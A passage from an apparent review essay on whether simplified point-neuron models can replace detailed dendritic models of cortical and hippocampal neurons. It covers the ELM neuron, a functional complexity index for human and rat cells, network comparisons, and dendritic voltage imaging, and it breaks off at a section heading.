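Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found one. They suspected that the seven-layer network needed its roughly 10 million parameters because of its design. A convolutional network has no memory, so at every millisecond it has to work out the state of the cell again from the raw input spikes. Their replacement, the ELM neuron, keeps a running state. The most compact version works as follows:

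1. Each input spike leaves a trace that fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
2. The model multiplies each trace by a weight and adds up those of neighbouring synapses, which gives one total per branch.
3. A network with one hidden layer takes the branch totals and the current memory values, and proposes a change Δm for each memory value.
4. Each memory value is updated by m<sub>new</sub> = κ m<sub>old</sub> + λ(1 − κ) Δm, where κ = exp(−Δt/τ), Δt is one millisecond and λ is a constant that allows larger updates.
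5. A weighted sum of the memory values gives the voltage and the probability of a spike.

With τ = 25 milliseconds, κ is 0.96, so a memory value that gets no new input fades to 37% of its starting size in 25 milliseconds. A version with 45 branches and 15 memory values beat the seven-layer network using 5,329 parameters, nearly 2,000 times fewer than that network has. More than half of the 5,329, 45 × 65 = 2,925, only set the strengths of inputs onto branches.

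| Copy of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | Voltage error (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.9117 | 2.29 |
| ELM with one memory value and no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.9255 | 1.60 |
| ELM with 45 branches and 15 memory values | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 0.66 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.9911 | 0.71 |

The number of variables also fell. Because all the traces fade at the same rate, the model can add them up by branch and track only the totals as they fade. Its state is then 60 numbers (45 branch totals and 15 memory values), whereas the compartmental model has 639 voltages and several times as many channel variables. For spikes at the soma under this kind of input, the cell therefore has a nearly closed coarse description with 60 variables.

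A coarse description of this cell still needs some of its internal structure. Accuracy fell clearly when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer or used fewer than about ten memory values. It also fell when they assigned inputs to branches while ignoring which synapses were neighbours. Within a branch, however, simply adding the inputs was enough. This fits Wybo and colleagues' earlier finding that a dendritic tree has far fewer independent compartments than branches.

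The integrate-and-fire neuron did badly, ranking about 88 silent milliseconds per second above the average spike. Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted version may have stayed below its threshold, so fitting may explain part of the failure. But the one-memory ELM has no such threshold and did only slightly better, so fitting probably doesn't explain all of it.

### A complexity index for human and rat cells

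In Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues' *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Beniaguev's group adapted the method to compare cells. For each cell, they trained a network with three layers of 128 units and measured how well it copied the cell, rather than looking for the smallest network that could. The final version appeared in *PNAS* in July 2026.

Their Functional Complexity Index is

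FCI = log<sub>10</sub>(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log<sub>10</sub>(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The index is log<sub>10</sub>(1000 × (1 − AUC)) divided by log<sub>10</sub>(100), which is 2. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. For one human cell from layers 2/3, the AUC was 0.99277, so the index is log<sub>10</sub>(7.23) / 2 = 0.859 / 2 = 0.43. For a rat cell from layer 2, the AUC was 0.99763 and the index was 0.19.

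Aizenbud and colleagues studied 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells, three from each of four groups of cortical layers in each species. They adjusted the input to each cell so that it fired once a second, and trained three networks per cell from different random starting points. The functional complexity index (FCI) averaged 0.3803 for the human cells and 0.2244 for the rat cells. In the team's data on Hugging Face, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the human cells range from 0.31 to 0.43 and the rat cells from 0.19 to 0.25.

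Converted back from the logarithmic scale, the averages mean that the fixed network ranks about six silent milliseconds per second above the average spike in human cells, compared with about three in rat cells. But even the worst human cell has an AUC of 0.99277, higher than the 0.9911 that Beniaguev and colleagues accepted for a good copy of the rat layer 5 cell. By that standard, three layers are enough for every human cell in the study.

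One reason may be that all 24 models had passive dendrites. Aizenbud and colleagues left out the sodium and calcium channels found in real dendrites because few models of these channels have been checked against experiments. The index therefore measures what the cell's shape and synapses contribute, and might be higher for both species if their dendrites were active.

To separate the effect of shape from that of synapses, they gave all the cells rat synapses. The human cells still scored higher on average, but by a smaller margin. Their human synapses differ from rat ones mainly in having stronger conductances and NMDA receptors that open more steeply with voltage. Adding either change alone raised the index only slightly, but adding both raised it significantly. They acknowledge that the evidence for steeper human receptors is mixed.

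Among 58 measurements of shape, the total area of the dendrites predicted the index best, accounting for 74% of its variance. The number of branches between forks accounted for only 29%. Adding more measurements improved the prediction until 23 of them accounted for all the variance, but this last result is uninformative because a linear formula with 23 measurements and a constant can fit any 24 points exactly.

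A larger cell may also have a higher index without doing any extra processing. Each model had two synapses per micrometre of dendrite, so larger cells had more inputs. The network and the number of training simulations stayed the same, so the network had to learn more weights from the same amount of data. This may explain part of the difference between species.

The index also varies by chance between training runs. For one rat layer 5 cell, the three networks gave 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31. That spread is larger than the average difference between rat cells in layer 5 and layers 2/3, which the study reports as statistically significant. The difference between species is much larger than the spread, and it also appears to hold whichever network is used. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by the same group, compares a human and a rat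 cell from layers 2/3 and reports that the networks copied the human cell less accurately at every depth tested.

### Training the cell itself

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) uses an artificial copy of a neuron to find out what tasks the neuron could perform. Its method, TwinProp, starts with a deep network that reproduces the detailed layer 5 cell with millisecond precision. Training the cell on a task requires knowing how a small change in each synapse would affect the error. This is easy to calculate in the copy, because standard methods can trace an error backwards through an artificial network. TwinProp uses these calculations to adjust the strength of each synapse on the detailed cell and its location on the dendrites.

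After this training, the single cell model classified images and sounds with high accuracy. It did significantly better than a perceptron, which sums weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and better than a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved XOR, 10-bit parity and random true-or-false rules.

A perceptron cannot compute XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. For the perceptron to fire for either input alone, each weight must exceed the threshold, and for it to stay silent when both are off, the threshold cannot be negative. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Parity extends XOR to more inputs, with the output depending on whether an odd number of them are on, so changing any one input reverses the answer. For ten inputs, no perceptron can get more than 638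 of the 1,024 patterns right, about 62%.

On harder tasks, the trained cell relied on nonlinear events across more of the dendritic tree. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors or voltage-dependent channels, or collapsed the dendrites. If function means the range of tasks a cell can learn under this method, a point neuron does not preserve it.

Moldwin and Segev had earlier trained the same layer 5 cell model in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, using the perceptron learning rule and only excitatory synapses. The cell had to fire for some input patterns and stay silent for others, or tell apart noisy versions of two patterns. It did about as well as an artificial point neuron, so the benefit of dendrites depends on the task and on how the synapses are set.

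XOR alone may not require dendritic branches. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated a cell in which a moderate amount of scattered input causes spikes, while too much causes a sustained voltage plateau that silences the cell. The cell therefore fires when one input is active but not when both are. This effect depends on when the inputs arrive, not on where they sit on the dendrites, so a point neuron with suitable calcium channels might also compute XOR, although a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron could not.

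### Hard to imitate and powerful

*The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), an announcement of the *PNAS* study, equates how hard a neuron is to imitate with how powerful it is as a computer. The announcement also links the result to human language and mathematics.

How hard a device is to imitate is not a reliable measure of its computing power. A device that scrambled its inputs by a fixed but arbitrary rule would be very hard for a network to copy, and would be useless for most purposes. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, is trivial to copy, yet a large enough circuit of NAND gates can carry out any computation that a digital computer can. Estimating how much a brain can do would therefore require knowing what its neurons do together as well as how complicated each one is.

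Comparing the cell to a seven-layer network also overstates how much a single cell can learn. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that only the first layer of the copy corresponds to the cell's synapses. The deeper layers represent the cell's shape and channels, which the researchers treat as fixed. Learning in their version of the cell would therefore change only the weights on its inputs, whereas training an ordinary deep network can change every layer.

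Spieler and colleagues also trained single ELM units on machine-learning tasks. In one task, the unit received an image one pixel at a time, about 16,000 in all, and had to decide whether a path connected two dots. It was right 77% of the time, while a standard transformer, the kind of network behind language models, failed to learn the task. But this unit had 150 memory values and about 100,000 parameters, roughly 20 times as many as the smallest unit that imitated the cell. Its success shows what an enlarged unit inspired by neurons can do, and Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from it about what single cortical cells can learn.

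TwinProp avoids this problem by testing the detailed cell model itself, but it still measures what the cell can do under an artificial form of training. The algorithm calculates the best change for every synapse from a complete copy of the cell. Spieler and colleagues also trained their model by tracing errors backwards, and they note that neuroscientists do not consider this method biologically plausible. A different learning rule in the brain might reach similar results, or it might leave most of the cell's capabilities unused. ELSC's description of the 2021 study also leaves the question of which capabilities the brain uses to future work.

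The smallest network that successfully imitates the neuron is more informative for coarse-graining than the largest, because it shows that a description of that size is enough under the conditions tested. The failure of other networks shows only that one kind of training did not find a good copy. An estimate of the brain's computing power that treats every neuron as a seven-layer network therefore depends as much on the choice of network as on biology.

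### Dependence on the inputs

Each artificial copy learns a neuron's response to a particular kind of input. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018) fitted a series of increasingly complex models to several types of neuron receiving lifelike input. They found that a simple model captured most of the response at the soma. This seems to conflict with the need for seven layers, but, as Aizenbud and colleagues note, the 2018 study considered only the voltage below the threshold for a spike.

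Voltage is much easier to predict than spikes. The one-memory ELM, which only adds up its weighted inputs, had a voltage error of 1.60 millivolts. Judging by the seven-layer network, whose error of 0.71 millivolts left 5.4% of the variance unexplained, the one-memory ELM explained about 73% of the variance. But its AUC for spikes was only 0.9255, meaning it ranked about 74 silent milliseconds per second above the average spike. An error of a millivolt or two hardly matters when the cell is far from threshold, but close to threshold it can determine whether the cell fires.

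The layout of the synapses also matters. Beniaguev and colleagues spread independent random inputs evenly over the whole tree, so neighbouring synapses rarely fired together in large numbers. If real inputs cluster on particular branches, they may trigger NMDA spikes more often and in more specific combinations. Simple addition within a branch, which was good enough for Spieler and colleagues' smallest copy, could then fail. Beniaguev and colleagues' journal version reports that their deep network generalised well to inputs very different from its training data, but this does not show that the much smaller ELM would too.

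Real input could also be simpler than simulated input. Neurons with related jobs often fire together, so a cell in a brain may encounter only a small part of the range of patterns in the simulations. A copy would then have less to learn, and the behaviours that make the cell hard to imitate might seldom occur. Firing rate matters too. Aizenbud and colleagues chose inputs that made every cell fire once a second, and they say this restricts their results to one regime. The reduced cell of Amsalem and colleagues was also less accurate at low firing rates when it had NMDA receptors.

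TwinProp goes furthest from random input because it fits synapse locations to the task. If brains arrange their synapses similarly, evenly spread random input would understate what dendrites contribute. If they don't, the trained cell's performance is weak evidence of how the cell normally works. Recordings from dendrites in living animals can help decide between these possibilities because they show how often branches produce local spikes.

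## The same circuit simulated with detailed and with point neurons

Even if a point neuron closely reproduces one detailed cell, its remaining errors might average out or feed back and grow when thousands of such neurons drive one another. To find out, researchers simulate the same network twice, once with compartmental neurons and once with point neurons. Each cell keeps its position and stays connected to the same cells, so any difference in activity must come from how the cells and synapses are modeled. Researchers judge function mostly by the activity of populations, and sometimes by the responses of single cells.

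Modellers tune synaptic strengths separately for the detailed and point-neuron versions of a circuit. A synapse far out on a branch may need a large conductance to have a small effect at the soma, and the same conductance in a point neuron would have a much larger effect.

A small example from Dai, Gratiy and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, shows how much this tuning can do. They connected 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory neurons at random and simulated them with up to 264 segments per cell, then as point neurons, and finally as two interacting populations with no individual cells. At each level they adjusted the parameters until the network produced synchronised bursts about 20 times a second. The shared bursting is hardly evidence that the three versions are equivalent, since they tuned each one to produce it. They meant the example only to illustrate their software.

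### Mouse visual cortex

The best-known pair of this kind comes from a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex that Billeh and colleagues published in 2020. The model has about 230,000 neurons of 17 classes. According to the Allen Institute, which built it, every neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same coordinates, sources and targets. In the detailed version, about 52,000 neurons in the centre are compartmental, surrounded by a ring of point neurons that prevents artefacts at the edge. The other version uses integrate-and-fire neurons throughout. Both receive spikes from 17,400 filters that stand in for the thalamus and can turn any film clip into input.

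The modellers tuned the networks on a single trial, with half a second of grey screen and half a second of moving stripes. They then showed both versions stripes moving in eight directions, for 2.5 seconds each. Dai and colleagues report that in both versions, firing rates and direction selectivity resembled recordings from mice across layers and cell classes. Simulating one second takes about three minutes on one processor core with the point version and a little over an hour on 384 cores with the detailed one.

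An earlier Allen model, of layer 4 alone, shows more clearly where the two kinds of network differ. Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues (2018), in *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, simulated 45,000 neurons, 10,000 of them compartmental. They then replaced every cell with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and kept the connections. One simplified network had synapses that act instantly, and the other had synapses whose current rises or fades over time. They tuned all three networks to the same average firing rates from mice.

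| Measure in layer 4 | Detailed cells | Point neurons, instant synapses | Point neurons, slower synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of excitatory input that comes from the thalamus | 41% | 53% | 68% |
| Cells silent when there is no stimulus | Half or fewer | At least three quarters | At least three quarters |
| Rhythm of the population | About 20 per second | Largely absent | 10 to 20 per second |

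The most informative row is the thalamic share, which is about 36% in mice, so the cortex's own connections multiply the thalamic input about 2.8 times. The detailed network multiplied it 2.4 times, and the point networks 1.9 and 1.5 times. The point networks reached roughly the right firing rates with the wrong mix of inputs, and the mix was less accurate in the one with more realistic synapses. Both point networks also responded more sparsely than the detailed network or the mice.

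The missing rhythm came back, a little slow, once the synapses had a time course, probably because it depends on how long inhibitory currents last. Giving synapses a time course adds very little computation to a point-neuron model. Arkhipov and colleagues couldn't say how much of the remaining mismatch comes from dendrites and how much from the crude way an integrate-and-fire cell spikes. They suggest testing this by giving point neurons the full set of ion channels that the detailed cells have at the soma.

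Some conclusions held at both levels, so point neurons alone would have been enough to reach them. When Arkhipov and colleagues made connections strongest between cells that prefer similar orientations, the cells were sharply tuned to the orientation of the stripes. When they assigned the connection strengths at random, most of the tuning disappeared in both the detailed network and the point networks.

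However, the "detailed" cells in both Allen models have passive dendrites, with voltage-dependent channels only at the soma. The layer 4 synapses also lack the voltage dependence of NMDA receptors. Arkhipov and colleagues say that models with active dendrites needed too much computation for such a broad study, and at the time predicted spikes at the soma only slightly better than passive ones. So these comparisons test whether a cell's shape and somatic channels matter in a network, but they do not test the effect of the NMDA spikes that made a single cell hard to copy.

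### Moving every synapse to the soma

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, built a model of a column of rat cortex whose synapses do include NMDA receptors. In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (2017), Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues converted the model's 31,346 neurons into point neurons. They fitted the simplified network to the detailed one, whereas the Allen researchers tuned both of their networks to recordings.

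Their method first moves each synapse to the soma and passes its current through a filter that imitates the trip along the dendrite:

τ di<sub>soma</sub>/dt = −i<sub>soma</sub> + w·i<sub>syn</sub>

i<sub>syn</sub> is the current at the synapse, w is the fraction that survives, and τ is the time over which the dendrite spreads it. For the far apical dendrite of a layer 5 cell, w could be below 0.1 and τ as long as 35 milliseconds, so a brief pulse there becomes a weak current that delivers less than a tenth of the charge over several tens of milliseconds. Rössert and colleagues measured w and τ by activating a test synapse on the dendrite and then at the soma while the cell received the same lifelike background input. The filter therefore includes the average effect of active dendrites under those conditions, but they say it can't reproduce nonlinear events on a particular branch.

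They next replaced each cell with an integrate-and-fire model that has 14 fitted parameters, including ones for the current and threshold shift that follow each spike. The fit failed for 6,412 cells, about a fifth, so they gave each of these the model of a randomly chosen cell of the same type whose fit had succeeded.

When Rössert and colleagues moved the synapses to the soma without adding a filter, fewer than half the spikes of excitatory cells coincided with the original ones, mainly because inhibition now acted directly on the soma. The network also developed fast oscillations that the original lacked. Filtering removed the oscillations and restored much of the spike timing.

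The main test compared how each version of the network responded to rising calcium outside the cells, which makes synapses more reliable. The detailed column switches from irregular activity to synchronised bursts at a critical calcium level of about 1.3 millimolar. Placing unfiltered synapses at the soma raised this level to 1.35 millimolar. Filtering the synapses restored the original level, and the final network of point neurons showed only minor shifts. In a simulated whisker deflection, individual cells mostly kept their own response patterns, which a population average could not show.

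Other behaviours survived less well:

- With less background drive than the main fitting condition, the point network was too active, and it never fell quite silent between bursts.
- The central cells' response to a volley of spikes from the thalamus was about 25% weaker.
- The response spread poorly. At the edge of the detailed column it grew with the number of thalamic fibres stimulated, but in the point network it hardly changed unless calcium was high.
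- Correlations between groups of cells faded over 176 micrometres instead of 284. At a distance of 300 micrometres, that leaves 18% of the initial correlation instead of 35%.
- Trios of neurons that repeat a precisely timed sequence of spikes appeared much less often.

Some of these differences may arise because the point network sat slightly further from its critical point. Raising the calcium concentration to within 0.02 millimolar of that point brought back the timed sequences, which became more common than in the original network, but did not fully restore the correlations. Rössert and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is due to a weakness of point neurons in general or of their particular method.

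The network was most accurate near the conditions used to fit it, called the operating point. Like other fitted models, it comes with no estimate of how far from that point it remains reliable. The same project later tested cruder assumptions common in point-neuron models. An abstract in *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (CNS*2018)* (2018) reports limitations for several of them but gives no figures.

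### What an electrode records

Whether a point neuron is good enough also depends on what is measured to check it. An electrode in the cortex picks up spikes and a slower signal, the local field potential, which comes mostly from synaptic currents. From this slower signal, researchers can work out where positive charge flows into cells (a "sink") and where it flows out (a "source"). The pattern depends on where the synapses sit along the dendrites, and a point neuron has no dendrites.

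In *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023) compared the detailed version of the Allen model with recordings from mice shown a bright flash. They measured how far the model's sinks and sources would have to move to match those of the typical mouse, on a scale where the most unusual of 44 mice scores 1. The original model scored 1.84. It also fired too much, so they adjusted its connection strengths until the firing rates fell within the range seen in mice. The score fell only to 1.26, and the overall pattern of sinks and sources barely changed.

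Rimehaug and colleagues then moved synapses without changing their strengths. When they put all the excitatory synapses of layer 4 excitatory cells on the basal dendrites, those cells' contribution to the current pattern doubled in size and changed shape, while their firing rate stayed essentially the same. Moving the synapses to the apical dendrites changed the pattern even more but also lowered the firing rate. They describe the separation as "neither perfect nor universal".

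The last change added input from a higher visual area and further adjusted synapse strength and placement, which brought the score down to 0.41. Firing rates had not shown that this input was missing. A point network tuned to those rates could have the same gap in its circuit, and the test would not reveal it.

A network's local field potential can be calculated without including dendrites in the simulation of its dynamics. *Building a model of the brain* (2021) describes a two-stage method from *Hybrid scheme for modeling local field potentials from point-neuron networks* (2015). A network of point neurons is simulated first, and its spikes then drive a separate set of branching cells with passive membranes, which are used only to calculate the field. The branching cells send nothing back to the network. This method is enough to calculate the field if the point network gets the spikes right,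 unless the field itself influences the neurons.

### From point neurons to detailed ones

Herrera, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute have since fitted point models to 6,460 recorded mouse and human cells, in *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks* (2025). They also converted the point version of the visual cortex model into a detailed one, starting with the point network because it takes less computation to run and is easier to tune. They matched each point neuron with a compartmental model, then calculated a conversion factor for the synapses between each pair of cell types so that the detailed cells would fire at the same rates.

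A conversion factor is needed because synapses in the point network inject a fixed current, while those in the detailed network open a conductance, so their current depends on the voltage. For an inhibitory synapse with a reversal potential of −70 millivolts, the driving force is 5 millivolts at −65 and 20 at −50, so the same conductance passes four times as much current at −50. A single factor can be right for only one of these voltages. Herrera and colleagues had to fine-tune the synaptic strengths again after the conversion to match recordings, so the point network was a good starting place for the detailed one but not interchangeable with it.

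### The trouble with retuning

An obvious objection to most of these comparisons is that the modellers adjusted both versions until they worked. The layer 4 model had four kinds of source and seven kinds of target cell, so the modellers could scale up to 28 connection strengths to match two average firing rates per cell type. With that much freedom, a network with quite different cells might well match the same rates. Agreement would then show that the parameters are flexible, but would be weak evidence that point neurons and detailed neurons do the same thing. Both Allen teams accept that other strengths would probably fit too.

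But the tuning used one second of activity, and the tests used much more. Nobody tuned the layer 4 networks to respond more sparsely to films than to stripes, or to lose their orientation selectivity when connection strengths were random, yet both the detailed and point versions did. This is real evidence, though it is stronger for broad trends than for quantities. The objection applies less to Rössert and colleagues' results, because they fitted each point neuron to its detailed counterpart and did not adjust the network as a whole to produce the behaviours they tested.

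Retuning also weakens the evidence against point neurons. Arkhipov and colleagues say that a better tuning procedure might have closed the gaps they found, so they can't claim that integrate-and-fire networks are unable to match the detailed one.

Real circuits can also perform similarly with quite different parameters. In the same conference volume as the Blue Brain abstract, Eve Marder describes a small circuit in crabs that drives a stomach rhythm. Many of its parameters differ two- to sixfold between animals. The animals cope equally well with large changes in temperature or acidity, and their differences show only when extreme changes make the rhythm crash. By analogy, two versions of a cortical model that agree on ordinary stimuli might behave differently under drugs, injury or unusual input. Rössert and colleagues saw a mild case of this when they lowered the background drive.

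None of the networks learned or performed a task. The Allen modellers held the synapses constant during each run and placed them at random on the dendrites, within set distances from the soma. If brains place synapses more selectively, as TwinProp did, these comparisons overstate how well point neurons can replace detailed ones.

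## Voltage recordings from dendrites in living animals and human tissue

We need recordings from dendrites in living animals to learn how inputs are arranged on them and how often their branches produce local spikes, because simulations can't show either. These recordings were hard to make until recently. An electrode measures the voltage at only one spot. Calcium imaging covers more of the cell, but calcium changes more slowly than voltage. Voltage imaging uses a fluorescent indicator in the neuron's membrane whose brightness follows the voltage, so a fast microscope can track several parts of one cell at once.

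Two voltage-imaging studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, in *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, conclude that a cortical cell's apical dendrites act largely as one electrical unit. Noguchi, Terada and colleagues studied cells in CA3, part of the hippocampus, and conclude in *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* that the dendrites form several independent computing units.

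| | Wong-Campos and colleagues | Noguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the whisker area of mouse cortex | Pyramidal cells in area CA3 of the mouse hippocampus |
| State of the mouse | Anaesthetised, or awake and quiet | Navigating a virtual environment for water |
| What the researchers changed | Light pulses that excite the cell, and puffs of air on the whiskers | The place of the reward, or the whole environment |

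### Shared voltage in the cortex

Wong-Campos and colleagues recorded three to five branches of a cell at once and compared the small voltage fluctuations between spikes. A correlation of 1 means that two branches rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For branches more than 300 micrometres apart, the correlation was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Imaging noise lowers these figures, and even two branches with identical voltages would have had correlations of only about 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. Dividing by those ceilings gives roughly 0.8 and 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 means that one branch accounts for only about a third of the variance in the other, so distant branches in awake mice had a good deal of activity of their own, although the researchers describe the voltage as largely shared.

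They also looked for brief events confined to a single branch. These occurred 0.67 times a minute under anaesthesia and 3.25 times a minute in awake mice, whose cells fired about 77 spikes a minute. None of the local events set off a spike at the soma. The sample was small, with nine cells and recordings about a minute long, and the recordings covered only some of each cell's branches. If the researchers recorded each awake cell for one minute, they saw about 29 local events, so the true fraction that set off spikes could still be as high as about 10%. But even if the whole tree produced ten times as many events and a tenth of them set off spikes, they would explain only about 3 of the 77 spikes a minute.

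These events lasted less than 5 milliseconds, so Wong-Campos and colleagues provisionally identify them as sodium spikes. NMDA spikes, which made the layer 5 cell so hard to copy, last much longer. The researchers saw something like them when they puffed air on the whiskers. The voltage in both the soma and the dendrites stayed raised for about 400 milliseconds, well after the puff had ended. This plateau may have driven the accompanying bursts of spikes, though it may also have come partly from continuing synaptic input. The researchers measured it in only four cells.

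Branches can share a voltage because current flows easily between them or because they receive similar input. When Wong-Campos and colleagues aimed light at one branch, the voltage rose mainly in that branch, so they attribute the similarity mostly to the input. An earlier study of lightly anaesthetised rats had found a correlation of about 0.75 even between the voltages of neighbouring cells. A single voltage was therefore a fair description of these cells because their branches were receiving similar input, and they might need more variables if the inputs differed.

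### Separate dendrites in the hippocampus

Noguchi and colleagues recorded from place cells in mice, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. The mice ran through virtual environments and got water at certain spots. In environments the mice knew, the dendrites' activity generally matched the soma's, according to *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), an announcement from UT Southwestern, where the team works.

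The match between the soma and dendrites broke down when the reward or environment changed. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, reports that after the researchers moved the reward, the soma and nearby dendrites quickly adopted a new pattern, while more distant dendrites kept information about the old reward sites for longer. After a switch to a new environment, distant dendrites adopted the new pattern before the soma and nearby dendrites did. When the mice rested afterwards, dendrites that had been active together during the run were still coordinated during sharp-wave ripples, the brief synchronised bursts that researchers associate with storing memories.

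Two calcium-imaging studies of CA3 are broadly consistent with this. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, found that dendrites were generally active together with the soma during virtual navigation, but less so the farther they were from it. They also saw fast dendritic events that were much weaker at the soma. Moore, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-cellular population imaging tools reveal stable apical dendrites in hippocampal area CA3*, found that apical and basal dendrites were tuned to places, much like the soma.

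In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power*, Attila Losonczy, who led the Noguchi study, says that dendrites "dramatically expand" what a neuron can compute. The recordings support a weaker claim, that a dendrite can for a while carry information missing from the soma's output. The neuroscientist Gabrielle Girardeau told Mesa that the dendrites might have inherited some of that information. CA3 cells connect densely to one another. If other CA3 cells learn a new environment first and their spikes reach the recorded cell's distant dendrites, those dendrites will show the new pattern before the soma does, even if they only pass on what they receive. In that case, the computing would have happened in the network.

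Voltage recordings from one cell look the same in both cases. One way to distinguish the cases would be to block the NMDA receptors on a dendrite without changing its inputs and see whether the early pattern disappears. Losonczy's team is still looking for the mechanism that couples clusters of synapses to the soma and uncouples them.

### Why the two results differ

Brain area may explain the difference. In *Variable Dendritic Integration in Hippocampal CA3 Pyramidal Neurons*, Makara and Magee (2013) activated synapses on thin CA3 dendrites and found that inputs arriving together produced a response much larger than the sum of their separate effects, mainly because of NMDA receptors. CA3 also generates synchronised activity, the kind of input that triggers these effects. But layer 2/3 cells have NMDA receptors too, so the difference is probably one of degree.

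Distance matters in both studies. In the hippocampus, mainly the dendrites far from the soma behaved independently, and in the cortex, the correlation between branches fell as they got further apart. But Wong-Campos and colleagues also recorded from distant branches, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

The state of the animal probably matters most. In familiar environments, the CA3 dendrites matched the soma fairly well, similar to what Wong-Campos and colleagues found in quiet mice. The mismatch appeared when the mice had something to learn. The cortical branches also became less alike when the mice woke from anaesthesia, though those mice never had a task. Wong-Campos and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other brain states, behaviours or cell types. Voltage imaging of the same cortical cells during learning would be a much better test than comparing two areas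 in two states.

### Interfering with dendrites

If dendrites matter for behaviour, changing their activity should change what an animal does. In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016), Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to report whisker deflections. Calcium activity in the apical dendrites of some layer 5 cells correlated with the weakest deflection a mouse could detect, and manipulating those dendrites shifted the detection threshold.

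*Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* describes an experiment in which mice had to relearn a task after its rule switched. The researchers activated inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex that act on the far dendrites of layer 5 cells. This impaired relearning but did not affect behaviour the mice had already learned. It also suppressed calcium activity in the shafts of the dendrites and reduced burst firing. Since the inhibition changed the cells' output as well as their dendrites, the learning deficit could have come from the reduced bursting.

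Another team, led by Xu Ninglong at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found that dendrites affect a cell's output during a task. Jiang and Zheng (2026) report in *China Science Daily* that mice had to classify sounds as high or low while the boundary between the two moved without warning, so they had to infer the current rule from their rewards. The researchers imaged the apical dendrite and soma of the same layer 5 cells in auditory cortex. The dendrite mainly carried the inferred rule, the soma mainly carried the sound, and both carried the animal's choice. Inhibiting the dendrites with light weakened the choice signal at the soma. The study's preprint, *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, concludes that the cell combines the rule and the sound nonlinearly.

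The experiment is good evidence that the dendrite contributes to the cell's output, but the task doesn't require a nonlinear dendrite. The correct answer depends on whether the pitch is above the boundary, and a point neuron that receives both can compute this by adding them with opposite signs. The mice also have to infer the boundary, which is harder, but the recordings don't show that a single cell does this.

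### Human dendrites

Surgeons sometimes remove healthy-looking brain tissue to reach a tumour or treat epilepsy, and researchers can keep slices of it alive for recording. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) discuss the first direct recordings from the dendrites of human cortical cells, made by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues in 2018 and Gidon and colleagues in 2020. Both groups found that the dendrites are electrically excitable.

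Human cells are also larger. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives the average total length of the dendrites of a layer 2/3 cell as 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. Signals therefore travel further in human cells and fade more on the way. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that the far dendrites of human layer 5 cells excited the soma less than those of rat cells did, even when the dendrites produced their own spikes. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex* makes a similar point about layer 2/3, but adds that human membranes may need less charge to reach a given voltage, which would partly compensate.

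This stronger compartmentalization has two opposite effects on coarse-graining. An isolated dendrite can process its inputs more independently, which is why *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* attributes more separate compartments to human cells. But a more isolated dendrite also has less influence on the soma's spikes, so if function means a cell's spikes, isolation could make a point neuron a better approximation.

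#### A spike suited to XOR

Gidon and colleagues found a new kind of calcium spike in the dendrites of layer 2/3 cells. Unlike ordinary spikes, these varied in height. They were largest when the input barely reached threshold and shrank as it grew stronger (study quoted in Synced, 2020).

A branch with this kind of response can compute XOR. Suppose that either of two inputs alone sets off a 50-millivolt spike, while both together produce only 20 millivolts. If the branch must reach 30 millivolts to influence the soma, it does so for either input alone but not for both.

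Gidon and colleagues measured the shrinking spike by injecting current, but they solved XOR itself in simulations, as *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic plateau potentials* notes. Some reviews still describe XOR as something that human dendrites do. *Local processors*, for example, says the spike can carry out XOR within a single branch. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, activated synapses on the far apical dendrites of the same type of cell and saw no XOR-like response at the soma. Gidon and colleagues injected current and recorded in the dendrite, so the two results don't directly conflict, but the XOR claim still lacks support from experiments with synaptic input.

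#### Are NMDA spikes weaker in human cells?

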